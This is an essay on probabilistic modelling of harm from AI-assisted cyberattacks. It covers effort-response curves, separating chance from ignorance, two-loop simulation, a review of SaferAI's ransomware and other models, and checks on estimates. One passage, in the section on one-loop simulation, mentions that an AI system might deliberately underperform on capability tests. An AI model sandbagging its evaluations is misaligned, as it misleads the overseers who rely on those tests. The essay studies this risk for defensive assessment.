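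Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend the use of probabilities. They argue that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, and that attack probabilities simply depend on more. Analysts can estimate them for the present defences and again after the defences change. They consider it nearly impossible to tell whether an attacker has noticed a new defence or changed plans because of it, so they would show decision-makers both the old and new estimates.

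Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with several counterexamples. In one, an attacker who has seen the defender's ranking of five possible attacks avoids the two ranked most likely and the two ranked least likely, which makes the ranking wrong. Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can also do their own research. In another example, plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has a 60% chance, so a conventional analysis predicts plan B and recommends protecting only against it. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether plan B would work, there is a 40% chance that they will drop it and try plan A. Given the losses that Brown and Cox assume, dividing the protection between the two plans would then save 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for protecting only against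 plan B.

These examples are persuasive for a single attacker who studies a single defender, but less so for a large population of attackers. People choose whether to commit burglary, yet a city still has a burglary rate, because one burglar's decision makes little difference to the total. Similarly, the share of criminal groups that spend more than $1,000 on a campaign can be a real frequency even though every group decides for itself. That frequency will change with conditions such as the price of AI and the strength of defences. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, included this kind of change in their estimates by letting attackers shift their preferences in response to security spending.

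The analyst can therefore treat the effort distribution as chance once the conditions are fixed. How strongly attackers respond to a change in conditions counts as ignorance, because one unknown answer applies to the whole population. For a state agency that has already chosen its target, no useful population exists, so Cox's approach of working out what the agency would do against each defence is better. Where that depends on information the defender lacks, Brown and Cox recommend listing the attack probabilities that remain possible and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

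### Separate spreads for randomness and uncertainty

A seismic fragility curve gives the probability that a structure fails at a given strength of shaking. Gauchy and colleagues point out that it is a family of curves, because nobody knows exactly how strong the structure is. Earthquake engineers have a compact formula for this family. To adapt the formula, the analyst replaces the strength of shaking with the attacker's spending, and the structure's capacity to withstand shaking with the effort that a target requires. Failure of the structure becomes success for the attacker.

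Ni, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Seismic Fragility Analysis for Structures, Systems, and Components of Nuclear Power Plants*, set out the usual form. The capacity is a median value multiplied by two random factors, one for randomness and one for uncertainty. Both factors are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. In terms of effort, the chance of success is

p = Φ[(ln(*e*/*M*) + β_U × *z*) / β_R]

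Here *e* is the attacker's spending and *M* is the best estimate of the median effort required. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. β_R is the spread due to randomness, such as differences between targets, and β_U is the spread due to ignorance about the true median. Each value of *z* gives a different curve, with 0 giving the median curve and 1.645 the 95th-percentile curve.

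Suppose the median required effort is $10,000, β_R is 1, β_U is 1.5, and attackers spend $1,000 each. With β_R at 1, one standard deviation multiplies or divides the required effort by about 2.7, so if the true median is $10,000, roughly two-thirds of targets need between $3,700 and $27,000. With β_U at 1.5, the analyst is 90% confident that the true median lies between about $850 and $118,000.

| Curve | Calculation | Chance of success at $1,000 |
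|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | Φ(−2.30 − 2.47) | about one in a million |
| Median | Φ(−2.30) | 1.1% |
| Average over ignorance | Φ(−2.30 / 1.80) | 10% |
| 95th percentile | Φ(−2.30 + 2.47) | 57% |

The median curve assumes the best estimate is right, in which case attackers spend a tenth of the median required effort. The natural logarithm of a tenth is −2.30, so with β_R at 1 their effort is 2.30 standard deviations below the median, and only about 1% of targets require that little.

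To average over ignorance, the analyst combines the two spreads as √(β_R² + β_U²), which is 1.80. The attackers' spending is then only 1.28 standard deviations below the median, and the chance of success is 10%. This is more than nine times the chance on the median curve, because a 1% chance can rise by dozens of percentage points if targets are easier than the analyst thinks but can fall by only one if they are harder. The highest 5% of the curves contribute more than a third of the average.

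On the 95th-percentile curve, the true median is about $850, and an attacker with $1,000 succeeds against 57% of targets. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* cautions that such bounds are easy to misread. The 57% means there is a 5% chance that targets in general are at least this easy, not that one target in 20 is.

Nuclear engineers often reduce the family of curves to one figure, the strength of shaking at which they are 95% confident that the chance of failure is no more than 5%. The formula is *M* × e^(−1.65(β_R + β_U)), which gives an effort of about $160 in this example. An analyst could compare that figure with the effort distribution to see how many attackers spend more.

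Testing can shrink β_U but not β_R. If further tests confirmed the median of $10,000 and cut β_U to 0.5, the average chance of success would fall from 10% to 2%, and the 95th percentile would fall from 57% to 7%. The tests could instead show that the median is much lower, which would raise the estimate. Before seeing the results, an analyst whose β_U reflects their actual uncertainty should expect the possible revised estimates to average 10%.

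The spreads also determine how likely campaigns are to succeed together. If 20 attackers each spend $1,000 on different targets, the expected number of successes is two, however the analyst divides the uncertainty between chance and ignorance. Treating each campaign's 10% chance of success as pure chance gives an 88% chance of at least one success. Treating β_U as one unknown shared by all 20 campaigns lowers that to 39% and makes many successes at once more likely.

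The lognormal form is convenient, but it has no plateau, so it implies that any attack will succeed given enough effort. Gauchy and colleagues question whether such ready-made shapes are valid, and they estimate their curves from simulations instead. A single measure on the horizontal axis can also mislead. For one heat exchanger, Ni and colleagues calculated a 95%-confidence figure of 0.26 g with one reference earthquake and 0.34 g with another that had a different mix of vibration frequencies (g is the acceleration due to gravity). Measuring attack effort in dollars could mislead in the same way, since $1,000 of computing and $1,000 of an expert's time may have very different effects.

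The analyst may also have put some of the spread in the wrong category. Researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested for this in a reactor safety study by re-sorting uncertain inputs and checking whether the study's conclusions changed. In the example here, swapping the two spreads, so that β_R is 1.5 and β_U is 1, leaves the average chance of success at 10% but raises the median curve from 1.1% to 6% and lowers the 95th-percentile curve from 57% to 33%. The swap wouldn't change the decision of a developer whose rule limits the average chance. But a developer who requires 95% confidence that the chance is below 50% would reject the release before the swap and allow it after.

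## Computing how often harm occurs

Once the analyst has sorted the inputs by whether their uncertainty comes from chance or ignorance, they can calculate the harm frequency, the expected number of harmful events per year. The calculation uses the effort-response curve, the number of campaigns, the effort distribution, and the probability that an attacker who succeeds at the task on the curve completes the rest of the attack.

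### The yearly rate

Suppose attackers of type *k* run λₖ campaigns in an average year. A campaign of effort *e* succeeds at the task with probability pₖ(*e*), and averaging this over the effort distribution fₖ(*e*) gives the chance for a campaign chosen at random. Success at the task causes harm only if the remaining steps also succeed, which has probability rₖ. A group that breaks into a bank's network, for example, still has to get the money out. Multiplying these terms and adding up the attacker types gives the harm frequency:

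Λ = Σₖ λₖ × rₖ × ∫ pₖ(*e*) fₖ(*e*) d*e*

If persistent attackers are also better at the remaining steps, rₖ depends on effort and belongs inside the integral.

If attackers start their campaigns independently and at random times, the number of campaigns in a year follows a Poisson distribution. Each campaign has some probability of causing harm, so the number of harmful events is also Poisson, with an average of Λ a year. The probability of no events in *T* years is then exp(−Λ*T*). Because the analyst doesn't know Λ exactly, this probability has to be an average over the possible values of Λ, written E:

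chance of at least one event = 1 − E[exp(−Λ*T*)]

When the number of campaigns is fixed in advance, the formula gives a slightly low result. For 20 campaigns that each have a 10% chance of causing harm, it gives 86%, and the exact answer is 88%. The difference disappears when each campaign is very unlikely to cause harm.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical year, attackers run 1,000 short campaigns of 10 attempts each and 50 long campaigns of 1,000 attempts each. Success rates across targets follow a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, so attempts succeed 1% of the time on average. The attackers who run long campaigns are also better at the remaining steps.

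| | Short campaigns | Long campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns per year | 1,000 | 50 |
| Attempts per campaign | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success at the task | 7.0% | 37.3% |
| Chance that the remaining steps succeed | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Harmful events per year | 0.070 | 0.187 |

The total is about 0.26 events a year, or one every four years, and the chance of at least one event in a given year is 23%. Long campaigns make up less than 5% of campaigns but cause 73% of the expected harm.

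The next table shows what happens if the analyst enters the capability in other ways. It assumes that nobody can do the task without AI.

| How capability enters the model | Events per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Flag set to "absent" | 0 | 0% |
| Success rate of a single attempt (1%) | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) curve | 0.26 | 23% |
| Same 1% rate on every target | 0.60 | 45% |
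| Flag set to "present" | 1.5 | 78% |

A test that reported only an average success rate of 1% would be compatible with every row. Setting the flag to "present" also changes which attackers look most dangerous, because it treats every campaign as successful at the task. This overstates the harm from short campaigns by a factor of 14 and the harm from long ones by a factor of less than three. Short campaigns then appear to cause two-thirds of the harm when they cause about a quarter, and a developer might aim its safeguards at the wrong attackers.

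The remaining-step probabilities are worth estimating as carefully as the curve. Doubling both doubles the harm frequency, whereas doubling the length of the long campaigns to 2,000 attempts adds only 0.02 events a year, because most targets that survive 1,000 attempts are very hard.

### Why the average rate is not enough

In the earlier example, 20 victims who shared one defence faced the same expected loss as 20 independent victims, but a much higher chance of no loss. The difference grows over time because random outcomes vary from year to year, while an unknown fact stays the same. In the table below, one harm has a known rate of 0.1 events a year. The other depends on an unknown fact, such as whether a model can defeat a widely used defence. There is a 10% chance that it can, which would make the rate one event a year. Otherwise, the rate is zero.

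| | Known rate of 0.1 a year | 10% chance of a rate of 1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected events in ten years | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one event in one year | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| Chance of at least one event in ten years | 63% | 10% |
| Average number of events in ten years, if any occur | 1.6 | 10 |

Waiting gives the analyst evidence about whether the AI model can defeat the defence. One year without an event lowers the probability that it can from 10% to about 4%, and three years lower it to about 0.6%. A single event would prove that it can, and the analyst should then expect another every year until somebody fixes the defence. When the rate is known to be 0.1 a year, the forecast stays the same whether or not an event occurs. Testing is therefore much more valuable for the harm with the unknown rate, but the analyst can't see this from a risk model that reports only the average of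 0.1.

### The two-loop simulation

*The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021) warns that analysts often mix up chance and ignorance when they run a model many times with random inputs. A two-loop simulation avoids this by drawing values for the unknown facts in an outer loop and the chance outcomes in an inner loop.

1. Draw one value for each unknown fact. These include the curve's parameters, the average gap between tests and real targets, the average number of campaigns, the shape of each effort distribution and the remaining-step probabilities.
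2. Keeping those values, simulate a year. For each attacker type, draw the number of campaigns from a Poisson distribution and give each campaign a starting date.
3. For each campaign, draw the effort and the target's success rate per attempt. Then draw whether any of the attempts succeeds.
4. For each success, draw whether the remaining steps succeed and, if they do, how much damage results.
5. Record the year's events and total damage. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for about 1,000 simulated years, then calculate the share of years with at least one event and the average damage.
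6. Return to step 1, draw new values for the unknown facts, and repeat the whole process about 1,000 times.
7. Report the average of the results from step 5 as the overall estimate, and their spread as the effect of ignorance.

For a question about ten years, each inner run should cover all ten years with the same facts. Redrawing the facts every year would treat uncertainty about them as if they changed at random from year to year. In the example with the widely used defence, this would raise the calculated ten-year chance of an event from 10% to 48%.

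The method is common in other fields, where it is often called "2D" or "second-order" Monte Carlo. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) describes a version for food safety and similar risks, where the analyst first draws a population's mean and variance, then draws individuals from that population. *Bayesian dose-response analysis for epidemiological studies with complex uncertainty in dose estimation* (2014) uses it for radiation. Some errors in estimating radiation doses affect everyone in a study and others affect one person at a time, so the researchers simulated 5,000 possible sets of doses for 2,376 people. Each set corresponds to one outer draw. A shared error shifts all the doses in a set, just as a mistake about an AI model's success rate would affect every campaign.

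To illustrate the outer loop, suppose the analyst in the worked example is unsure of the remaining-step probabilities. The true values could be a fifth of the estimates, equal to them, or five times as high, with the same multiplier for short and long campaigns.

| Multiplier | Probability | Events per year | Chance of an event in one year | Chance of an event in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
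| 0.2 | 50% | 0.05 | 5% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | 0.26 | 23% | 92% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.28 | 72% | nearly 100% |
| Average | | 0.26 | 19% | 67% |

Putting the average rate of 0.26 into the formula would give 23% for one year and 92% for ten. The averages in the table are lower because many of the expected events would come in clusters if the highest multiplier is correct. That case has only a 10% probability but accounts for half of the expected events.

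When campaigns don't affect one another, as here, the analyst can calculate Λ for each outer draw and use the exponential formula instead of an inner loop. This is faster and adds no random noise. If an inner loop is too short, its noise can be mistaken for uncertainty about the inputs. With 100 simulated years per outer draw, an estimate of a 23% chance would typically be off by about four percentage points even if the analyst knew every input exactly. With 1,000 years, the error would be about 1.3 points.

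The inner loop is worthwhile when the damage varies a lot between events. If nine in ten harmful events cost $1 million and the tenth costs $100 million, the worked example has an expected loss of $2.8 million a year, but few years would have a loss near that amount. Most would have no loss, and about one in 40 would have a loss of at least $100 million. The inner loop is also the natural place to model campaigns that affect one another.

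### When one campaign affects another

Attack campaigns can depend on each other through shared discoveries, detection and patching. *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* cites the backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi as an example of overlooked dependence. Nuclear engineers install several backup generators so that one failure doesn't matter, but these stood close together, and the 2011 flood made them useless at the same time.

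**Shared discoveries.** Suppose someone publishes software that makes each attempt equivalent to ten earlier attempts. In the worked example, short campaigns would then succeed 22% of the time and long ones 50% of the time, raising the harm frequency from 0.26 to 0.47. In the simulation, the analyst draws one publication date for each simulated history and uses the higher curve for every campaign that starts after it. A sudden failure of an AI company's safeguards can be modeled the same way. Publication may also attract new attackers, so the average number of campaigns can rise on the same date.

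If the discovery is instead a flaw in a product that many victims use, the analyst should draw the target's success rate once for the product and use it for every campaign against that product. If all 50 long campaigns attack the same product, they still cause 0.187 events a year on average. The chance of at least one event falls from 17% to about 15%, while the chance of two or more doubles from 1.5% to about 3%. The effect would be much larger if the remaining steps usually succeeded, but they succeed only 1% of the time, so they stop most campaigns even when the product is easy to break.

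**Detection.** Each failed attempt gives defenders an opportunity to notice the attacker. If each failure has a 1% chance of ending the campaign, the success rate falls only from 7.0% to 6.7% for short campaigns, but from 37% to 18% for long ones. The harm frequency falls from 0.26 to 0.16. In the simulation, the analyst makes a random draw after each failed attempt to determine whether the campaign can continue.

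So far this affects only the campaign that defenders detect. It makes campaigns dependent on one another when a victim warns other companies, or when an AI company uses one banned account to find others that use the same method. The analyst can model this by raising the chance of detection for all similar campaigns after the first one is detected. The size of that increase is unknown, so it belongs in the outer loop.

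To account for patching, the simulation has to process campaigns in date order and close a flaw when its patch takes effect. Suppose 50 long campaigns a year, about one a week, all rely on the same flaw. Defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each campaign, and a patch protects everyone five weeks after the first detection. On average, the fifth campaign is the first that defenders notice, and five more take place before the patch arrives. Only about ten of the 50 campaigns then face a vulnerable target, so the harm from long campaigns falls by about four-fifths.

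Real patches don't stop attacks immediately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites British government agencies' findings that criminal forums usually have a working exploit within a week of a patch's release, because attackers study the patch to find the flaw. About 10% of devices may still lack the patch four months later. The share of vulnerable targets in the simulation should therefore fall gradually, and the number of campaigns may rise for a few weeks before it falls.

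Dependence between the steps of a single attack can change the expected number of events. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that most current models assume their parameters are independent. They consider this rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has three steps, and the analyst thinks the success rate of each is equally likely to be 5% or 35%. If the three rates are unrelated, the whole attack succeeds 0.8% of the time on average. If one underlying capability makes all three low or all three high, the average is 2.15%. The analyst can account for this by drawing that capability once in the outer loop and using it to set the success rate of every step.

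Each of these additions requires more estimates. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and that modelling defenders' responses adds uncertainty. They mention keeping a simpler model and updating it often as an alternative. How much detail is worthwhile is disputed. For a one-year estimate, it seems sensible to begin with one shared capability, one possible publication date and a simple patching rule, and to add detail only if it changes the result much.

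### SaferAI's nine cyber models

In December 2025, SaferAI published the most detailed attempt so far to calculate harm from AI misuse. The paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies the method of Murray and colleagues to nine scenarios, each with an attacker from RAND's scale, a target and a way of attacking it.

| Attacker level | Scenarios |
|---|---|
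| OC1 | Invoice fraud through phishing emails |
| OC2 | Data theft with purchased passwords; stealing login details to sell to other criminals |
| OC3 | Knocking services offline by flooding them with traffic; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large companies |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a smaller electricity company; sabotage of a large one |
| OC5 | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer |

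The steps of each attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or stealing passwords.

SaferAI gives full details for ransomware against small companies. The modellers assume that, without AI, about ten criminal groups (with a plausible range of one to 40) would each launch about 200 attacks a year. These figures are rough. To estimate the number of groups, the modellers started with 700 ransomware "affiliates" (groups that rent ransomware from its makers) and multiplied by estimated fractions, such as the share that attacks small companies. They chose 200 attacks a year after different kinds of evidence gave estimates of 150, 350 and 400.

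The groups have a 60% chance of getting in, 50% of running their software, 70% of gaining administrator rights, 65% of spreading through the network and 80% of doing the intended damage. Multiplying these gives about 11%, so roughly 220 of the 2,000 attacks each year succeed technically. About 30% of the victims of those successful attacks pay.

**Capability as the hardest task solved.** To estimate how AI changes these numbers, the experts assumed that a particular benchmark task was the hardest an AI system could reliably solve. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, which is built on real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The modellers ranked the tasks by difficulty.

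Converting test results into inputs for a risk model can change them drastically. The best system on record for BountyBench was OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, which found five of 47 flaws when allowed three tries at each. Those five ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, and their ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the modellers treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and none of the harder ones. The system had actually missed 12 of those 14 and found three that were much harder. The procedure, which the paper calls imperfect, discards how often the system succeeds on difficult targets, the information most needed for a curve.

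Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts whom SaferAI approached provided estimates. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which alone required 50 estimates from each person, each with a range and a written explanation. After a first round, they discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the modellers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists and had one human expert look for implausible values.

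In the ransomware scenario, where simulated and human experts can be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times theirs. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low, although the nine human experts could also be wrong.

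AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected annual loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in phishing by amateurs. A system able to solve every task in both tests would raise losses further. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios, but the number of attacks per group was never the largest contributor. AI helped most with the attack steps of getting in, running software and doing the final damage.

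Espionage and ransomware against large companies were the exceptions, with expected losses falling slightly once attackers had AI. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall occurred because the estimates for attackers without AI had long upper tails, which the simulated experts often replaced with narrow, symmetrical ranges. This lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. These two results are therefore weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful.

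SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions, and they are based on systems that are now old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks that its developer ran. Kassianik and colleagues have since measured a much higher score for an open-weight model, so a system that solves all of Cybench is no longer far off.

### One loop instead of two

Murray and colleagues use a single simulation loop to combine the estimates. In each run, they choose one expert at random, draw a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiply the values to get an expected annual loss. Taking all the values from one expert prevents a run from mixing one expert's optimism about defences with another's pessimism about the number of attackers. The losses from many runs form a distribution.

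All the randomness in this loop represents ignorance. If the experts agreed exactly on every factor and were certain of their answers, the distribution would shrink to a single number, although real losses would still vary from year to year. This loop corresponds to the outer loop, with an average replacing the inner one.

Murray and colleagues list a two-level simulation as a possible extension. They left it out "to preserve parsimony and interpretability in this first pass", and stress that the method would still apply. They made similar choices elsewhere, such as using the same family of distributions for every factor.

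For common crimes, the simplification introduces little error. If 220 ransomware attacks succeed in an average year and are independent, chance alone would usually move the total by only about 15, or 7%. Uncertainty about whether there are one or 40 criminal groups matters far more. For sabotage of a large electricity company, which might happen once in decades, the expected annual loss is a poor guide to any particular year, and a decision-maker would want to know the chance of a very large loss. Both SaferAI papers acknowledge that their method handles such extremes poorly. Experts give ranges for average damage, which don't show how bad the worst attacks could be.

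A second loop would not fix errors that affect all nine models together. Murray and colleagues point out that every estimate assumes the capability tests are accurate. If testers failed to draw out the AI system's full capability, or if the system deliberately underperformed, all the models would underestimate risk. They expect this possibility to matter more than any other parameter. In a two-loop simulation, the analyst would draw the size of the testing error once per outer run and apply it to all nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues also leave out any link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. The analyst can add this link in the outer loop by making the number of attackers depend on the success rate drawn in the same run.

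### Replacing the benchmark entry with a curve

In the SaferAI models, the probability of each step depends on whether the previous step succeeded and on the hardest benchmark task the AI system can solve. For any step that testers can reproduce, a measured curve can replace the benchmark. The step's probability becomes ∫ p(*e*) *f*(*e*) d*e*, and the other steps can still use expert estimates.

Getting into a small company's network is a natural candidate for an effort-response curve. Suppose tests show that an AI agent succeeds in 30% of single attempts, and that its success rates across companies follow a Beta(0.6, 1.4) distribution. By SaferAI's standard, the agent can't do this task, because it succeeds in less than 90% of attempts. Experts told only this might leave the probability of getting in at 60%, the figure without AI. But with ten attempts on the same company, the agent would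 get in at least once 74% of the time, if failed attempts don't raise the alarm. With the other steps unchanged, about 268 of 2,000 attacks a year would succeed, instead of 218.

The analyst would have to change how SaferAI counts attacks. The ransomware model counts each attempt by a group to use an exploit on a particular device, so ten attempts on one device could count as ten attacks. With the curve, those ten attempts must count as one campaign.

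If several steps use curves, the simulation also has to divide the attacker's effort between them. A group that can afford 1,000 attempts in total can't make 1,000 attempts at each of five steps. The simulation can handle this by subtracting what the attacker spends on each step from the budget and ending the campaign when the money runs out.

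## Checking and reporting the estimate

A simulation will produce a harm frequency even from bad inputs, so someone who did not build the model should check it before anyone relies on the result. They should start with the curve, then check the data the analyst has combined with it.

### A reviewer's checks

| Check | Sign that it has failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The curve has levelled off | Success is still rising at the largest budget tested | Treat the last point as a lower bound, and test further |
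| 2. The curve and the attacker data use the same unit of effort | The curve is in tokens and the attacker data are in months, with no stated conversion | State the conversion and how uncertain it is |
| 3. Each step has its own evidence | One benchmark score sets the probability of several steps | Find other tests, or give those steps a shared error in the outer loop |
| 4. Each elicitation gain counts once | The analyst adds a bonus for better software to a curve measured with that software | Go back to the record of single attempts |
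| 5. Attempts are independent | Attempts at the same task succeed or fail together more often than chance allows | Fit a spread of success rates |
| 6. The test had defenders | Nothing in the test could notice or stop the agent | Add detection, using a range of rates |

Some of these errors are large. SaferAI's ransomware model has five steps. If a benchmark overstates the AI system's chance of success by a fifth at every step, the estimated chance of completing the attack is about 2.5 times the true one. Double counting can cause an even larger error. Suppose a test counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts works, and reports 30%. An analyst who enters 30% as the success rate of one attempt, then gives the attacker ten attempts, gets 97% instead of the correct 30%.

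Independence is easy to check if testers ran each task at least twice. When a model succeeds in 30% of attempts and every task is equally hard, two attempts at one task should both succeed 9% of the time. If they both succeed 25% of the time, the tasks vary widely in difficulty, and the fixed-rate formula will overstate how much repeated attempts raise the chance of success.

A lack of defenders, as on the Zero Energy range, is harder to correct for because the test contains no information about them. The analyst has to take a detection rate from another source. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of detection after each failure halved the success rate of long campaigns.

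Modelers can also test the reviewer. Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after secretly replacing three of them, and the reasons for them, with false ones. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one expert, and planted errors may be easier to spot than an assumption the whole field shares. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also warns that reviewers who receive a finished model may shift their own estimates towards its numbers. Having several experts build their own models first would avoid this but cost more.

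### Finding the most useful measurement

In the simplest form of sensitivity analysis, the analyst moves one input at a time from a low plausible value to a high one. The table shows this for the worked example with 1,000 short campaigns and 50 long ones, which gave 0.26 harmful events a year. The ranges are illustrative.

| Input | Range | Events per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the remaining steps succeed | A fifth of the estimate to five times the estimate | 0.05 to 1.28 |
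| Number of long campaigns | 20 to 125 | 0.14 to 0.54 |
| Exponent of the curve's tail | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.22 to 0.29 |
| Attempts in a long campaign | 500 to 2,000 | 0.23 to 0.28 |

Here, spending the next grant on studying what happens after a break-in would narrow the result far more than spending it on more attempts per task. Running more attempts would give a precise exponent, but that would barely narrow the result.

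Changing one input at a time can miss effects that appear only when several inputs change together. SaferAI therefore used Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much the whole distribution of total risk changes once one factor is known. No single factor explained most of the uncertainty in its nine models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a similar exercise for networks of linked events. Analysts would vary the starting probabilities to see which ones push risk towards a limit, and could then set intermediate limits on those probabilities as early warnings.

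An input can have a large effect on the estimate and none on the decision. The measure that captures this is the information value:

value of knowing X = average result of the best decision made after learning X − average result of the best decision made now

Suppose each harmful event costs $50 million, and a developer could prevent 80% of events with safeguards that cost $12 million a year. At 0.26 events a year, the safeguards would save about $10 million, so they aren't worth buying. But there is a 10% chance that the remaining steps succeed five times as often as estimated. In that case the safeguards would save $51 million, for a net gain of $39 million. Finding out beforehand whether they do is worth 10% of that, or about $3.9 million a year. Knowing the exponent is worth nothing for this decision, since no value in its range would justify the safeguards.

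*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* gives a less obvious case. An owner must choose one of three protection systems, and the middle one looks best. Learning that system's strength is worth €81,000, but learning the strength of the cheapest system, which the owner was going to reject, is worth €459,000 because it might turn out to be strong enough. An AI developer may likewise learn more from testing a cheap safeguard it had ruled out than from retesting the one it prefers.

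These values assume that a study would settle the question completely, so they are upper limits on what to pay for one. A study with a limited sample is worth less, and the same method can estimate its value by simulating the data it might produce. The value of studying several inputs may differ from the sum of their separate values, because two facts may be useful only together, or either may make the other redundant.

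### Comparing the no-AI case with the record

Analysts can best check the part of the model that describes the world without AI. They set the AI system's contribution to zero, predict the number of incidents in some past year, and compare it with the records. SaferAI's ransomware model implies about 66 ransom payments a year by small companies in its scenario. If a quarter of victims who pay report it, the records should show about 16, and a count of 150 would mean that something is badly wrong.

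The check must use records that the modellers did not. SaferAI set its no-AI values largely from historical rates and incident reports, so agreement with those same reports would be weak evidence that the model is accurate. Analysts should also compare the counts at intermediate stages, since a model with twice the true number of attackers and half their true success rate would still get the total right.

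Poor data limit all such comparisons, and there are no data on attacks that have never happened. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* explains that attackers publicise mainly their successes, victims stay quiet to protect their reputations, and figures more than a year old may no longer apply.

Once attackers have AI, its predicted effect can be checked too. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If consistent yearly estimates of real damage show no change, that is strong evidence against the model, but it doesn't show which part is wrong. Attackers may have been slow to adopt AI, or defenders may have improved faster than expected. SaferAI's models leave out the second possibility because they hold defences constant.

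History provides very little evidence about the rate of rare catastrophes. If a model predicts one event in a hundred years and is right, the probability of ten years without an event is 90%. If the true rate is ten times higher, the probability is still 37%. A decade without a catastrophe therefore favours the model over the higher rate by less than 2.5 to 1. Even 30 years without one are compatible with a rate of one every ten years.

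Analysts can test a model better by checking its predictions of the more common events that come before a catastrophe. A model that predicts 50 serious break-ins a year is clearly wrong if investigators find 150. But if it also assumes that one break-in in 5,000 ends in disaster, there will realistically be too few break-ins to test that figure, so it has to come from engineering studies and expert judgement and be given a wide range.

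### Multiplying estimates or asking for the total

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has questioned whether multiplying so many estimates is a good idea. He suggested showing cybersecurity experts everything known about a new AI system and asking them directly how much damage it would do in a year. The experts would have far more information about the system than its scores on two benchmarks. They could also account for possible effects that SaferAI's models leave out, such as attacks multiplying once they become profitable, defenders spending more as losses mount, and the easiest targets running out. Roger thought that omitting effects this large matters more than getting one step slightly wrong.

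He was also unimpressed by agreement on narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the modellers have already decided that for them. He still wanted experts to explain their totals, with explicit calculations where possible, so that others could audit them.

SaferAI's modellers replied that experts had told them narrow questions were easier to reason about. With a broad question, each expert may picture a different attack, and nobody can tell a real disagreement from a misunderstanding. Splitting the model into parts also shows where the risk comes from, which a developer needs to know when choosing safeguards. The modellers cited research in favour of splitting questions up, though they admitted it was old and might not apply to this kind of model.

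They conceded that they did not know whether the gain from narrow questions remains when the answers are multiplied together, and that they had not tested the two approaches against each other. They agreed that relying on two benchmarks was a serious limitation, and that their models do not capture how attackers and defenders react to events. They hoped to collect direct estimates in future and use them to calibrate the detailed models.

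The ransomware model multiplies about eight factors. If a direct estimate of the total is typically wrong by a factor of ten, multiplying is more accurate only if each factor is typically within a factor of about 2.3 of the truth, assuming the errors are independent. If the errors are all in the same direction, each has to be within a factor of about 1.3. Success rates that testers have measured might be that accurate, but SaferAI's estimate of the number of criminal groups is not, because it ranges from one to 40.

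A measured curve therefore answers part of Roger's objection, because it replaces a guess based on a benchmark with observed success at the task itself. It still doesn't account for how attackers and defenders react. Analysts should estimate the total both with the model and by asking experts, who should answer before they see the model's result. If the two estimates differ by more than about a factor of five, the analyst should find out why before publishing either.

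### False precision

Readers may mistake a figure such as 0.26 events a year for a measurement and remember it after they have forgotten the assumptions. Critics can fairly object that the second digit is meaningless when one input is uncertain by a factor of five in each direction. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting a range, for example 25% to 50% instead of 40%, with the methods and assumptions behind it. For the worked example, an honest summary would be "about one event every four years, but possibly one in 20 years or more than one a year".

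Ranges can be falsely precise too. SaferAI compared the width of each expert's ranges with how far that expert's best guesses were from the group average. An expert who knows that colleagues disagree should usually give a wider range. The correlation between width and distance varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some were about as confident when their guesses were far from the average as when they were close to it.

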